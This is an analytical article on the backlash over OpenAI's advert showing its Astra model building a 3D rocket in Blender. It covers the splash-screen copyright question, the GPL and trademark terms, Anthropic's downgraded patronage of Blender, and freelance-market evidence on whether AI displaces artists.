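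These answers have limited authority. Volunteers write them, and the page warns that copyright law on screenshots varies by country and advises anyone unsure to consult a lawyer. Other open-source guidance is more protective of artwork. Blender Market's *Understanding the GNU GPL License*, a help page for people who sell Blender add-ons, explains that a program's copyright doesn't normally cover a screenshot or video of what the program produces. The exception is a program that fills the screen with its own text or art, because the copyright in that art then also covers the recording. In *Licence for a Game*, a forum discussion about the free image editor GIMP, Ofnuts (2018) took this exception to include splash screens. Blender's splash screen covers only part of the window, so the exception doesn't fit it exactly.

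The GPL may also be the wrong licence to look at. Blender often gives away the scene file behind a splash screen so that users can study it, and the Blender Foundation's *Asset Bundles* page offers several of these files under Creative Commons licences, which set standard terms for sharing creative work. The file for an earlier splash screen by Kobierska, a small feathered dinosaur for Blender 2.92, is under CC BY-SA 4.0. That licence allows commercial use but requires credit, and anyone who adapts the work has to share the result on the same terms. The *Asset Bundles* page did not list a file for the cave lion in June 2026, a month before Blender 5.2 came out, and the release page credits Kobierska without stating a licence. An artist can also offer the same work under more than one licence, so the cave lion's terms may differ from the dinosaur's.

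The licence matters only if OpenAI needed one. Under both US and UK copyright law, filming a picture counts as copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's consent. Both have exceptions that can cover a picture in the background of a film.

In the United States, a filmmaker can argue that the use was *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to matter legally. Courts consider how long the work is on screen and how clearly viewers can see it, including its size, focus and lighting. If the use is more than trivial, the filmmaker can still argue fair use. A court then weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the film shows, and the effect on the work's market.

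*Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* shows that a work can appear on screen for only a few seconds and still support a copyright claim. The producers of a television comedy, *Roc*, had decorated the set of a church hall with a poster of a quilt by the artist Faith Ringgold. All or part of the poster appeared in nine shots, the longest of which lasted about four seconds, for a total of less than 27 seconds. A lower court ruled for the broadcasters, but a federal appeals court in New York overturned the ruling in 1997. The judges held that the poster was visible enough for the use to be more than trivial, and stressed that the producers had used it as decoration, one of the main purposes Ringgold had made it for. They did not decide whether the use was fair and sent that question back to the lower court.

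OpenAI could argue that its case differs from Ringgold's in an important way, because somebody chose her poster to make a set look right, whereas Blender displays the cave lion to everyone who opens that version of the program. A splash screen also identifies the program that is starting, and OpenAI could say it showed the picture for that reason and not as art. But the film is an advertisement, which generally makes fair use harder to establish, and OpenAI could have avoided showing the picture by turning off the splash screen in Blender's settings or starting the shot a moment later.

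UK law applies a different test. Under section 31 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, including a work in a film does not infringe copyright if the inclusion is "incidental", which the Act does not define. The Court of Appeal considered the term in 2003, in a dispute between the Premier League and Panini over football stickers. Panini argued that the club badges on the stickers were incidental because the players happened to be wearing them. The court disagreed because the badges were part of the stickers' appeal to collectors, who wanted to see players in the proper kit. It asked why the work had been included, and accepted that the reason could be commercial as well as artistic.

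On that approach, the intentions of the people who made OpenAI's film would matter a great deal. If they recorded Blender starting up and paid no attention to what appeared in the window, they would have a reasonable case that the cave lion was incidental. The case would be weaker if they kept the shot because Blender users would recognise the picture. Their intentions are not on record, and nobody has published how long the cave lion is visible or how much of the frame it fills. The written descriptions of the film mention Blender but not the animal, which suggests that it appears only briefly, though it could still be full-screen and sharp.

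No court has ruled on the film, and there is no sign that Kobierska has brought a claim. OpenAI could argue that the GPL permitted the use or that it needed no permission. Kobierska could answer that the company had not met the licence's conditions and that the use was neither trivial nor incidental.

### Credit and endorsement

OpenAI credited the source of the MIT clip, but nobody has reported a credit for Kobierska. Her case for a credit is strongest if the cave lion has the same Creative Commons licence as her dinosaur. UK law also gives artists a right to be named, but the artist has to assert it first, and it doesn't apply when a film includes the work incidentally. The equivalent US right covers only a narrow class of works, such as paintings and small signed editions of prints, and is unlikely to cover a picture that a company distributes with software.

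Blender users' custom on crediting artists is clearer than the law. The Foundation names the splash artist on its release page, and trade sites did the same in short news items. OpenAI could have followed this custom with one line in its announcement. The omission looks worse because OpenAI carefully credited the MIT footage, though it needed someone's cooperation to get a good copy of that 1979 recording, while the cave lion image appeared on the screen automatically.

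A credit probably wouldn't have satisfied Kobierska and might have made matters worse. She objected to being associated with OpenAI, and a credit would have made that association more visible. An artist in her position would want OpenAI to ask first and to accept a refusal.

Few viewers would conclude from a splash screen that its artist supports the company behind the advert, and most wouldn't know who made the picture. American law on false endorsement and the British law of passing off both depend, roughly, on whether the public is likely to be misled about such support, and a few seconds of an uncredited picture is weak evidence of that. The risk is greater among people who know Kobierska's work and might wonder whether she had sold it to OpenAI, a question she answered in a post within a day.

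### Whether Astra trained on her work

The cave lion picture appears in the film because Blender displays it, and it would appear in the same way if Astra had never processed any of Kobierska's work. The film is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on the picture.

The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI trained Astra on this picture. The picture became public with the test version of Blender 5.2, shortly before the finished program came out on 14 July 2026, and OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. AI companies usually finish collecting most of their training material well before a launch. Her dinosaur, an older work, has been online for years as a picture and as a free Blender file, so a company that gathers material from the web at scale could easily have collected it. It is not known whether OpenAI did.

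Training is nevertheless a likely reason for the strength of feeling about the film, because many artists object to AI companies training on creative work. Some object even when the licence allows it. One commenter on the Blender Foundation's draft policy, *Guidelines for AI-enabled features*, said they had published a lot of work under Creative Commons licences. The commenter knew that Creative Commons regarded AI training on such work as lawful, but said that it still "feels like a violation". People who released work before such models existed agreed to let others share and adapt it, but may not have imagined a company using it to train a product that makes pictures or 3D models.

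### The complaint on behalf of Blender

The Blender user who posted on 3 September had a broader target and ended the post by demanding that OpenAI stay away from "human-made art". An earlier line makes more sense as disbelief that OpenAI had picked Blender of all programs, though it can also be read as an attack on Blender for taking part. On the first reading, the user didn't necessarily believe that Blender had agreed to anything.

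The user seems to be arguing that a community made Blender so that people could learn to make things themselves, and that OpenAI went against that purpose by using it to advertise a machine that makes things for them. Creative Bloq also claimed that the film presents independent artists as superfluous, but the user's objection doesn't depend on that, since someone could think artists will always have work and still dislike seeing Blender used this way.

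The first premise is mostly true. Blender began as the in-house software of a Dutch animation studio, and a company called Not a Number later tried to build a business on it. When that company shut down in 2002, Ton Roosendaal, one of its founders, started the Blender Foundation to rescue the program. The company's investors agreed to sell the rights for €100,000, and volunteers and thousands of donors, some of whom still use Blender, raised the money in seven weeks.

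Blender still has volunteers and small donors, but full-time developers now do much of the work, and large companies help to pay them through the Blender Development Fund. The fund's corporate supporters have included Google, Meta, Adobe, Netflix and Epic Games. Some of these companies develop generative AI, so Blender had connections with the AI industry long before OpenAI's film.

The second premise is true of the rocket scene. The third is harder to assess because the community set out its aims in a licence, and the licence's terms on who may use the program differ from the premise.

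### What the licence permits

The GPL allows anyone to use Blender for any purpose, as the Blender Foundation's *Blender is Free Software* confirms, and makes no exception for advertising or AI. A company must publish source code only for versions it distributes, so it can run Blender, or alter it for its own use, without sharing anything. OpenAI could therefore use Blender in the film without asking, paying or giving anything back.

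The licence also doesn't cover what people make with the program. The Foundation tells artists that their pictures, films and scene files are their sole property. The licence doesn't cover a scene that Astra builds either, but Blender's terms don't address whether anyone can hold copyright in a model's output.

The Foundation says that anyone who publishes a script that calls Blender's Python interface, as Astra's scripts do, must release it under the GPL. So if OpenAI published the scripts behind a demonstration, it would have to let others copy and change them. This duty doesn't apply to scripts it keeps private, and nothing in the Foundation's rules suggests that writing these scripts would bring the model under the GPL.

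The Foundation can't easily change the licence to exclude companies it dislikes. Many contributors hold copyright in their own parts of the code, and a licence that excluded AI companies would no longer let everyone use the software for any purpose. Even if every contributor agreed to a new licence, people could keep using existing versions under the old one.

### The name and the logo

The GPL does not cover trademarks, so Blender's name and logo have separate protection. The Blender Foundation has registered Blender as a trademark in the United States and the European Union. Its trademark policy allows anyone to use the name without permission to refer truthfully to the program. The Foundation asks businesses not to suggest that it sponsors or approves of their products, and not to display Blender's name more prominently than their own.

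The film seems to stay within these rules. The man asks for a 3D model in Blender and Astra makes one there, so the reference is truthful. No viewer could mistake the film for one of Blender's own, and the published accounts mention no claim of a partnership.

The use of Blender's logo is slightly less straightforward. The Blender Foundation's *Logo* page allows others to use it only to credit the program or link to it, and only as a secondary brand. The Foundation reserves commercial use for itself and rarely grants exceptions, which must be requested. But Blender's answers on licensing allow the logo to appear in screenshots of the program, with or without the splash screen. If the logo was visible in OpenAI's film only because Blender was open, the screenshot rule seems more relevant. Placing a separate Blender logo next to OpenAI's to advertise a feature would be more questionable, but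 nobody has reported that.

A viewer might still assume that the two organisations were working together, since software companies often announce such partnerships. Blender users had a particular reason to consider this possibility, because the Foundation had announced an arrangement with one of OpenAI's main competitors four months earlier.

### Anthropic's money

At the end of April 2026 the Foundation announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had become a Corporate Patron of the Development Fund and would pay €240,000 a year. In *AI developer Anthropic becomes Blender's latest Corporate Patron* (Thacker, 2026), CG Channel's Jim Thacker compared this to the salaries of four full-time developers and estimated that each patron at this level supplied about 7% of Blender's funding. That implies total funding of roughly €3.4 million a year.

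The Foundation planned to spend the money on core development, including the Python interface used by AI models and by artists who automate repetitive tasks. Around the same time, the Foundation's experimental team, Blender Lab, released a connector that lets Claude inspect a scene, look for faults and change many objects at once. The connector uses an open standard, so models from other companies can use it too.

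Thacker found that users' reactions on social media ranged from calling the deal a smart move to vowing never to donate again. In Creative Bloq, Ian Dean quoted somebody who had used Blender since 2007, thought the patronage went against everything they loved about it, and suggested that Blender ask its community for money instead. Another user told the critics to calm down and read the press release, saying Anthropic was only a donor and had no part in development. The mood was already tense, according to 80 Level's *Blender CEO On Anthropic Funding*, because Andrew Price, whose donut tutorial is a well-known introduction to Blender, had publicly supported generative AI.

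Francesco Siddi, Blender's chief executive, said on the project's livestream that the donation was for the Blender software and that "this is not an AI takeover". He said it came with no conditions, like donations from companies such as Meta. He accepted that people had every right to criticise the decision, and urged them to keep donating as individuals because their money helps keep Blender independent.

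The Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy* supported his defence. It says that donors gain no power over the project's direction and that a donation doesn't imply agreement with the donor's products or strategy. Thacker was a little more cautious about influence. Patrons have a contact on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation discusses its annual grant plans with corporate members. A patron that provides 7% of the funding can't dictate anything, but the Foundation would notice if it left.

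The arrangement lasted a few days. On 1 May, Siddi apologised in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* (2026) for not consulting contributors more widely beforehand, and announced that Anthropic's contribution would become a one-time donation, a change Anthropic supported. Siddi promised stricter procedures for accepting donations and a clear position on generative AI, and said that Blender had no generative AI features and no plans to add any.

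Siddi did not concede that taking the money was wrong. Thacker (2026), in *Anthropic's patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation*, reported that Siddi explained further on the social network Mastodon. He personally saw no difference between Anthropic and the fund's other large corporate members, but he respected that many people did. Membership could look like a relationship because it involved a contact person and, usually, a logo on the fund's website. A donation required neither. Blender kept the money, and Anthropic's logo disappeared from the site.

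### Whether OpenAI funds Blender

There is no evidence that OpenAI funds Blender. GamingOnLinux (2026) listed the donors at Anthropic's level in April as Epic Games, Netflix, Wacom, Pico XR, Bolt Graphics and the programmer Aras Pranckevičius, but not OpenAI. CG Channel reports on new corporate members, even one that gives €30,000 a year, and had published nothing about an OpenAI donation by August. OpenAI could still have made a smaller or later gift, but a donation from it would almost certainly have made news after the row over Anthropic's.

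If OpenAI pays nothing, some users may feel that it is benefiting from other people's donations. Blender's licence allows anyone to use the software without paying, including millions of individuals and studios that make commercial films. The reaction to Anthropic also suggests that a donation wouldn't have helped OpenAI much. Anthropic offered a substantial sum, and many of its critics wanted Blender to refuse it because they disliked the connection between the two, which a payment would make closer.

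The two companies also advertised different things. Anthropic presented its connector as help with debugging scenes and making bulk changes, and Dean thought Claude had gained "some breathing room" because Anthropic did not present it as a replacement for artists. He wrote this before the Foundation changed the arrangement, so he may have underestimated the anger. But his point helps explain why OpenAI's film could offend people who had tolerated Anthropic's donation, because most artists find sorting out a messy scene a chore, while many enjoy the work of designing a rocket.

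### Why users may resent a lawful use

A user can accept that Blender's open-source licence left OpenAI free to show the software and still think that it shouldn't have. The Blender Foundation also distinguishes between permitted uses and those that serve its mission. In its press release about Anthropic, it said that it maintains interfaces which people and companies can use for purposes "beyond what's aligned with Blender's mission", and that it regards this as part of software freedom.

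Some artists also have a practical reason to worry. In a discussion of *AI Contributions Policy Proposal*, a draft by the Blender developer who posts as brecht, one artist described showing work in communities that distrust generative AI or are openly hostile to it. The artist always lists the software used for each piece, usually with Blender first, and states that no generative AI was involved. If that ever became untrue of Blender, the artist would largely have to stop using it. The artist also complained that the old argument over whether digital art is real art had returned, with people now asking how anyone can be sure that an artist really sculpted something in Blender.

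The artist was writing about AI-generated code inside Blender, but OpenAI's film could add to the same suspicion. Until recently, a detailed Blender scene was fairly good evidence that somebody had spent hours making it. The film showed a very large audience that a model can make such a scene on request. Artists may now have to show sketches or recordings of work in progress to people who would once have taken their word. Astra's abilities would have caused this problem even without the advert, but the film publicised them and named Blender.

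Members of the community disagree about more than whether to support or oppose AI. In *From Blender MCP to 3D-Agent*, a Blender Artists forum thread about the Claude connector, one user called a complete ban on generative AI the minimum that was morally defensible. Another had no objection to AI itself and blamed the people who violate copyright. The second user might accept a model trained only on licensed material, which the first would presumably still reject.

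Blender's draft guidelines for AI features rule out making artwork or 3D shapes from written prompts. They allow research into tools for repetitive work if the models can run on users' own machines and were trained on lawfully licensed material. Blender already has one such tool, which removes the grain from rendered pictures. The draft also lists the automatic placement of a character's joints as a possible assistive feature, but a commenter objected that this would replace the work of animators and riggers, the specialists who build a character's movable skeleton.

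Under Brecht's proposal, contributors to Blender itself should not submit AI-generated pictures or 3D models, but they may submit code written with AI if they understand it, test it and take responsibility for it. Some users also wanted to ban AI-written code. Developers replied that nobody could enforce a ban, because good code looks the same whoever wrote it, and that it would only encourage people to lie.

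Both drafts deal with what goes into Blender, so neither would stop a model like Astra from operating the program from outside.

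## Does the film say artists are no longer needed?

Joe Foley wrote in Creative Bloq that the film's message is that artists are "superfluous", which he apparently inferred from the rocket scene. No published account quotes anyone in the film as saying this, and none mentions a 3D artist in it. His inference combines a judgement about OpenAI's attitude to artists with a prediction about the market for their work. There is a fair amount of evidence about that market from before Astra's launch, but very little from after it.

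### The critics' argument

Replacement means a machine does the work and nobody hires the person for it any more. With assistance, the machine does part of the work, but the person still directs it, judges the result and gets paid. Artists also worry about losing skill, which can happen even to people who keep their jobs, because someone who spends the day correcting a machine's models gets little practice at making their own.

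The same software can have any of these effects. An architecture firm that starts using Astra to furnish its houses might give its 3D artist more ambitious projects, keep her on to tidy up Astra's work, or let her go.

Neither Foley nor the people he quoted set out the argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. The film shows a machine doing skilled work for anyone who asks.
2. People who can get the work this way will stop paying artists for it.
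3. By celebrating this, OpenAI treats artists as superfluous.

The film shows Astra doing skilled work, and early users got similar results with props and buildings, though characters still needed a lot of correction. But it doesn't show anyone losing a commission. The man seems to want the rocket for his own amusement. Before Astra, he would probably have downloaded a free model or gone without, because few people hire a 3D artist to make a living room ornament. The film also seems to include a fashion designer, who presumably still has clients. A scene of a games studio giving Astra a job it used to give to a freelancer would have supported the critics much more directly.

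The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the people who do pay for creative work will stop.

### Paid work before Astra

Such changes tend to appear early on freelance websites, because clients post one job at a time and can stop as soon as they find another way to get the work done.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared postings for jobs that AI could automate with postings for more manual jobs. A general slump would have reduced both, so this comparison isolates the effect of AI better than counting postings before and after. Postings fell by 21% for writing and coding and by 17% for image creation, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which summarises the study. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports double-digit falls in graphic design and 3D modelling after the release of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion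 and DALL-E 2. These findings probably come from the same study. The fall in 3D modelling is a little surprising, since those programs made flat pictures. Perhaps some clients had only wanted a picture of a 3D object and could now generate one.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT came out, individual freelancers who still found work had 4.7% fewer jobs and 5.1% less monthly income. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) recounts that they found similar losses in design, image editing and art after the release of image generators. Rajpal's *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse.

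*AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* contrasts these losses with the results of Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that demand on the freelance site Upwork fell for text and coding but not for images. The two findings may not conflict. Liu and colleagues studied the effects of ChatGPT, which at that time wrote text but didn't make pictures, so illustrators were unlikely to lose work to it. If so, demand fell for each kind of work once a machine could do it, which would be worrying for 3D artists after Astra.

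The most recent figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026). Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's job categories and compared them with the jobs clients posted.

| Type of work | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork postings, first half of 2026 | Change from a year earlier, in percentage points |
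|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 1.02% | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | 0.14% | 1.34% | +0.04 |
| Art and illustration | 5.91% | 1.10% | -0.14 |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.30% | 10.47% | -0.14 |
| Web and mobile design | 0.15% | 5.16% | -0.68 |

Illustration and graphic design each lost 0.14 points, but illustration is a much smaller category, so the loss was about a ninth of its share and little more than a hundredth of graphic design's. Illustration is also the work in this table that people most often asked ChatGPT to do. They hardly ever asked it for 3D models, and 3D work held its share. But web design also lost share, even though few people used ChatGPT for it. Some clients may have switched to other AI tools, which these data don't cover.

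The Upwork data end in June 2026, about two months before Astra launched. If 3D artists kept their share of the work because models were still poor at 3D, they may soon lose it.

These figures are also shares, not numbers of jobs, and a category can keep its share of a shrinking market while its workers lose work. That could have happened on Upwork, because Chin and colleagues mention that postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall between 2023 and 2025, so postings overall must have fallen too. They don't give the totals for 2026.

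OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers complement each other, and the paper emphasises that there is no simple pattern of substitution. Yet 43 of the 63 categories it examined, about two-thirds, changed as substitution would predict. Categories that people used ChatGPT for relatively often lost share, and those they used it for less often gained. The other 20 did not fit this pattern, so the paper is right that substitution can't explain everything.

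The study's evidence that AI assists freelancers comes from postings that asked for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed budgets for these jobs were about 52% higher than for other jobs in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So clients were buying larger projects and paying about the same for an hour's work. A single posting might ask for AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics. This benefits the freelancer who gets the job, but the study doesn't show whether the client would otherwise have hired several specialists.

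Many freelancers get help from AI while also losing work to it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Of those 11, ten used AI, seven said it was replacing work, and six were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said AI could produce a logo in 15 minutes, down from three to five days, and that many people were losing their jobs as a result. The sample is far too small to measure job losses, but the interviews show why an artist who uses these tools every day might still dislike OpenAI's film.

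### What game developers reported

GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), a survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference, covered more than 2,300 people who work in games. GDC published it in January, so the answers reflect earlier models than Astra. Of the respondents, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, and only 7% thought it was having a positive one. Visual and technical artists were the most negative of the large groups, at 64%. The share of all respondents who saw a negative effect was 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024, but GDC changed the survey in 2026 and warns that comparisons between years are difficult.

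Artists' dislike of AI was much more common than the use of AI to make art. Just over a third of respondents used generative AI at work, and 19% of those, or about 7% of all respondents, used it to generate assets (the models, pictures and sounds that go into a game). Far more used it for research and brainstorming (81%) or for everyday tasks such as email (47%). One solo developer who works in visual art could not compete without some AI but refused to put any of its output into a game.

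The survey also gives little evidence that AI was already the main cause of job losses. Some 28% of respondents had been laid off in the previous two years. Among people affected by layoffs, only 6% said their employers had cited automation or AI, compared with 43% for restructuring and 38% for budget cuts. Employers may not have given every reason, and some workers blamed AI adoption in their written answers. AI can also lead to layoffs indirectly, even if no model can do an artist's work. A programmer in India described investors squeezing studios in order to put their money into AI.

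Job counts for whole industries are even weaker evidence of the cause. Tom May's 2025 opinion piece in Creative Bloq cites 7,000 job cuts at the advertising group WPP but doesn't establish how many were due to AI.

### Correcting the machine's work

Rajpal argues that freelancers are moving from producing work to checking it. Clients generate a first version themselves, notice that something is wrong, and pay a freelancer less to fix it than they once paid for original work. The freelancer then spends less time practising the craft. If the models later improve enough to make these fixes unnecessary, the freelancer loses that work after their original skills have faded.

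Rajpal's main example is translation. Clients often pay less for correcting a machine's draft than for translating from scratch, even though an error in a fluent sentence can be hard to spot. His other example is programming. He relies partly on interviews from a study still in progress, and he doesn't test the argument on visual art.

It could easily apply to 3D work, though. Because Astra is weak at characters, studios have a reason to generate a figure and pay an artist to fix how its knees and elbows bend. The artist would need to know a good deal about anatomy and animation, but a client who thinks Astra has done most of the job may not want to pay much for that knowledge. An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), which Rajpal cites, found that people pay less for work made with AI even when its quality is the same.

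3D artists might fare better than translators, because a translator correcting a draft usually has to follow the source text, while an artist working on a generated scene can change the design. The artist may also enjoy having a rough version to react to. How much skill the artist keeps depends on whether the client pays for design decisions or only for repairs.

### Whether learning Blender still makes sense

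Someone still learning Blender has more reason to worry than an established artist. The program takes months of practice to learn, often on simple objects that nobody would buy, and Astra can now make many of those objects in minutes. Beginners can reasonably ask whether the practice will ever be worthwhile.

The freelance studies give them some reason for concern. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that in fields where AI complements human work, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. Their example of such a field was machine-learning programming, so the result may not carry over to 3D art. But many freelancers start with small, easy jobs, and the same study found that demand fell most for short-term jobs of the kind AI can take over.

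Students who want to work in games were already worried before Astra. In GDC's survey, 74% of students were concerned about their job prospects because of the shortage of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced workers who had lost their jobs, and AI. GDC surveyed only about 50 students, so the percentage is rough.

Blender can still be worth learning for reasons other than a career. Many people learn it as a hobby, and a machine that models well doesn't spoil that, just as strong chess programs haven't stopped people from playing chess, although hobbyists' achievements may seem less impressive to others. The Norwegian owner of an independent studio told GDC that the company had no use for tools that make its assets, because "creating the game is what gives us joy". People who know Blender can also get more out of Astra, since they can see what is wrong with a model and fix it by hand.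 A student in Illinois said that using AI at school would run counter to the goal of learning to make games.

None of this guarantees a beginner an income. It may still make sense for them to keep learning Blender but stop counting on it for a living.

### The case for wider access

Astra's supporters say it gives people who could never model or program a way to make things. Tom Krcha makes this argument cheerfully in his post about a 3D designer at everyone's fingertips. Willison (2026) gives a small example in *blend URL Viewer*. He loves the Fabergé Easter eggs made for Russia's imperial family and had always thought it would be fun to create new ones based on popular culture. In September, when he was enjoying working with Astra and Blender, he started by generating a picture of an egg themed on the television series *Pluribus*. It is hard to see how his project took work away from an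 artist.

The benefit can also be commercial. A German solo developer told GDC that it was acceptable to use AI for anything that one person and a few freelancers couldn't manage, because "it is worse to NOT make the game". If the game would not otherwise be made, AI may even create work, for instance for a musician the developer can now afford to hire.

In other cases, the same product can both make creative work available to new customers and replace people who were paid to do it. OpenAI's *Higgsfield AI ships new video features in a day with GPT-6 Astra* promotes a company whose customers can make video adverts from a prompt and ask for 100 variations of a successful one, including versions for different countries. OpenAI mentions small businesses that could never afford a video advert before, but not larger companies that may now stop paying an editor to adapt their adverts for each country.

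Wider access can therefore go together with lower earnings for artists. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 businesses each pay an artist $2,000 for a short animation, or $200,000 in total. Then a cheap AI tool comes out, and 40 of those businesses start making their own animations, as do 900 others that never had one. There are now 1,000 animations instead of 100, but artists earn only $120,000. The business owners who celebrate and the artists who complain are both right about their own situation.

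Artists could also end up earning more. If enough of the 900 newcomers liked the results and later wanted something better, artists would recover the lost income. This happens only if people can tell good work from adequate work and are willing to pay more for the better work.

Writing in Creative Bloq, Tom May complained that companies call the change "democratisation" while charging $20 a month for skills that took artists years to learn. He also expected everyone's work to start looking alike.

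Experiments partly support the last point. Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertising copy and measured its quality by real clicks on social media. Some wrote without AI, some got a language model's feedback on their own drafts, and some started from a draft the model had written. Non-experts who received feedback caught up with the experts. Experts who started from the model's draft did worse than experts without AI. Adverts that began as model drafts were also the most alike, as *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes.

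Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, found something similar in an experiment with 486 people. When the model rewrote people's ideas, the ideas improved a good deal but became less varied, and people felt less ownership of them. When the model only offered suggestions or asked questions, the ideas still improved, with no loss of variety or sense of ownership.

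The man in OpenAI's film has the model make the first version, which is the approach that produced more uniform results in these experiments. But the experiments tested older models on written ideas and adverts, so they are only indirect evidence about rockets in Blender. Based on these results, a client who wants something distinctive still has a reason to hire an expert, though one who only needs something decent may be happy with a non-expert who has good software.

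### Cheaply cloned games

A cloned game could cost artists money even if no one replaces them in a job. Independent developers usually live on sales, so they lose income if players buy a copy instead of the original or can't find the original among the copies. The 5 September post expressed a fear of such copies.

People began using Astra to imitate well-known games almost immediately. On 4 September, GAMINGbible's *Footage shows terrifying new OpenAI tool create Call of Duty Nuketown dupe* (2026) covered a copy of Nuketown, a popular map from the shooting game *Call of Duty*. Demonstrations resembling *Super Smash Bros.*, *Sonic the Hedgehog* and *The Simpsons: Hit & Run* followed. All these games come from large companies with lawyers, which probably have less to fear from an amateur's copy than a developer with one small hit does.

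The reviewers were not impressed. Haddick (2026) titled her article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Lets People Remake Existing Games, But Worse*, and VICE thought that calling the remakes games would insult the low-effort ones people already make for app stores. If the copies stay this bad, few players will choose them over the originals. They could still be a nuisance in online stores, where small developers already struggle to get noticed.

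Small games are much easier to copy well. A puzzle game with one clever rule and simple graphics may have taken its developer a year of experiments, most of which failed, but someone copying it needs only the version that worked. Copyright can protect the code, pictures and characters, but it generally doesn't protect the rules, so a copy with new artwork may be legal. People copied successful small games long before Astra, but they needed programming skills or money. The maker of the *World of Warcraft* fan game in Tripo AI's press release says he is neither a game developer nor a designer.

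It is harder to copy what keeps a large game popular, such as years of updates and a community of players. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (August 2026) concluded that AI could generate a jumping plumber but could not build and sustain the next *Super Mario Bros.*, then added "Yet." It also quotes Shumer, who predicts that small teams directing agents could one day build a game as big as *Grand Theft Auto VI*, with a studio paying for the computing. Some artists could then own games that once needed hundreds of people, while many of those people might have no job.

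OpenAI's example from the games industry, *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is about original work by professionals. It describes a tool for game developers that lets models edit scenes and test games inside the engine. Playco turned one "grey box", a rough level made of plain shapes, into three games with different themes. The 50% reduction in manual fixes was relative to the previous model, so it shows that Astra makes fewer mistakes but doesn't show that Playco needs fewer artists than it did before AI.

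### A worked example: the "Asstra" parody

The making of "Meet Asstra", a parody of OpenAI's film, shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI has replaced anyone. The wet-wipe company Goodwipes released it online with OK Future, a new four-person advertising agency. In the one-minute film, people give orders to an AI system while sitting on the toilet. The agency made it in four days using several AI tools, including Astra.

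Frank Cartagena, the agency's founder, described the work to Muse by Clios and to Digiday, a trade publication about media and marketing. The table compares the conventional production he described with what his team did.

| Part of the work | Conventional production | "Asstra" |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, script and storyboard | Agency and client | Agency and client |
| Performances | Several actors | Characters and voices generated with AI, based on the team's detailed character studies |
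| Setting and costumes | Several locations, production design and wardrobe | Generated images, which the team checked for consistency |
| Filming | Director and full crew | No shoot; the team directed the characters through software |
| Pictures projected on the walls | Visual effects artists | Generated images |
| Editing | Editors | People at the agency; two of its four credits include the word "editor" |

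The people who missed out on work were therefore mostly actors, crew members and visual effects artists. The visual effects artists are the closest to the Blender users who objected to OpenAI's film, since they might well have built the projected scenes in 3D. The people who had the idea, directed it and edited the result kept their work.

The team had plenty to do. It generated dozens of views of each character so that the same person would appear from shot to shot, and made sure that a brick wall and shelf behind an interior designer were still there when the camera returned. The AI tools produced garbled text and objects that changed shape, and kept generating closed toilet seats even though the film is about people using the toilet. The team left in some mistakes it knew about, including products that were slightly too big, because it wanted to release the film while people were still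 talking about OpenAI's.

The team had only four days and worked in shifts around the clock, according to Digiday's *Inside agency OK Future's AI 'pressure cooker' experiment with Goodwipes*. One member threatened to quit at 2 a.m. but returned at 7. Digiday could not establish whether anyone received overtime pay. Cartagena called the pace unsustainable and said he wouldn't recommend it as a normal way of working.

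Digiday reports a projected production cost of $700,000 but doesn't say who made the projection or how much the agency spent. Goodwipes hasn't calculated its savings. Meredith Diehn, its head of marketing, said only that the parody cost less than the company would have paid for a location scout, a production team, a director and editing.

Cartagena told Muse by Clios that without AI tools "this film just does not exist". A conventional version would have taken weeks, and by then the joke might have been stale. If he is right, nobody would have spent the $700,000, and the actors and crew lost nothing on this particular film. The $700,000 is a saving only if Goodwipes would have made the film without AI, so the figure doesn't show that AI took that money from film workers.

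Cartagena's explanation is plausible, but he has an agency to promote, and his claim applies only to this script. Goodwipes could have filmed a simpler parody in a few days with a couple of actors and one bathroom. It would have looked cheaper, which might not matter in a toilet joke, and it would have given a few people paid work. Goodwipes might also have spent what it paid for this film on a different advert with a crew.

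AI is more likely to replace actors and crews in later adverts. OK Future treated the parody as a demonstration for future clients. Cartagena says the agency wants to keep working with actors and crews and doesn't consider AI a blanket replacement for shoots. But a client who has seen what four people can do in four days may be less willing to pay for a shoot, even when the advert could wait six weeks. Measuring that effect would require comparing the agency's or Goodwipes' spending on film crews over several years, and neither has published those figures.

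### Does OpenAI treat artists as superfluous?

In the film's rocket scene, one man makes one object without an artist. OpenAI can advertise that without believing that nobody needs artists, and its other material suggests a more limited view. Playco's tool is for professional developers, and the engineer who built a house with Astra stressed how many decisions he had made himself. Even if Astra eventually takes a lot of work from 3D artists, it doesn't follow that OpenAI was celebrating this in the film.

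The critics can reply that the film is what most people saw, and it left those professionals out. OpenAI showed the artist's program and the finished model, but nobody who had learned to use the program. Its launch slogan also covered everything people do on a computer, which is nearly all of a 3D artist's job. An artist who watched the film on the day OpenAI's president announced the AGI era had good reason to take it personally.

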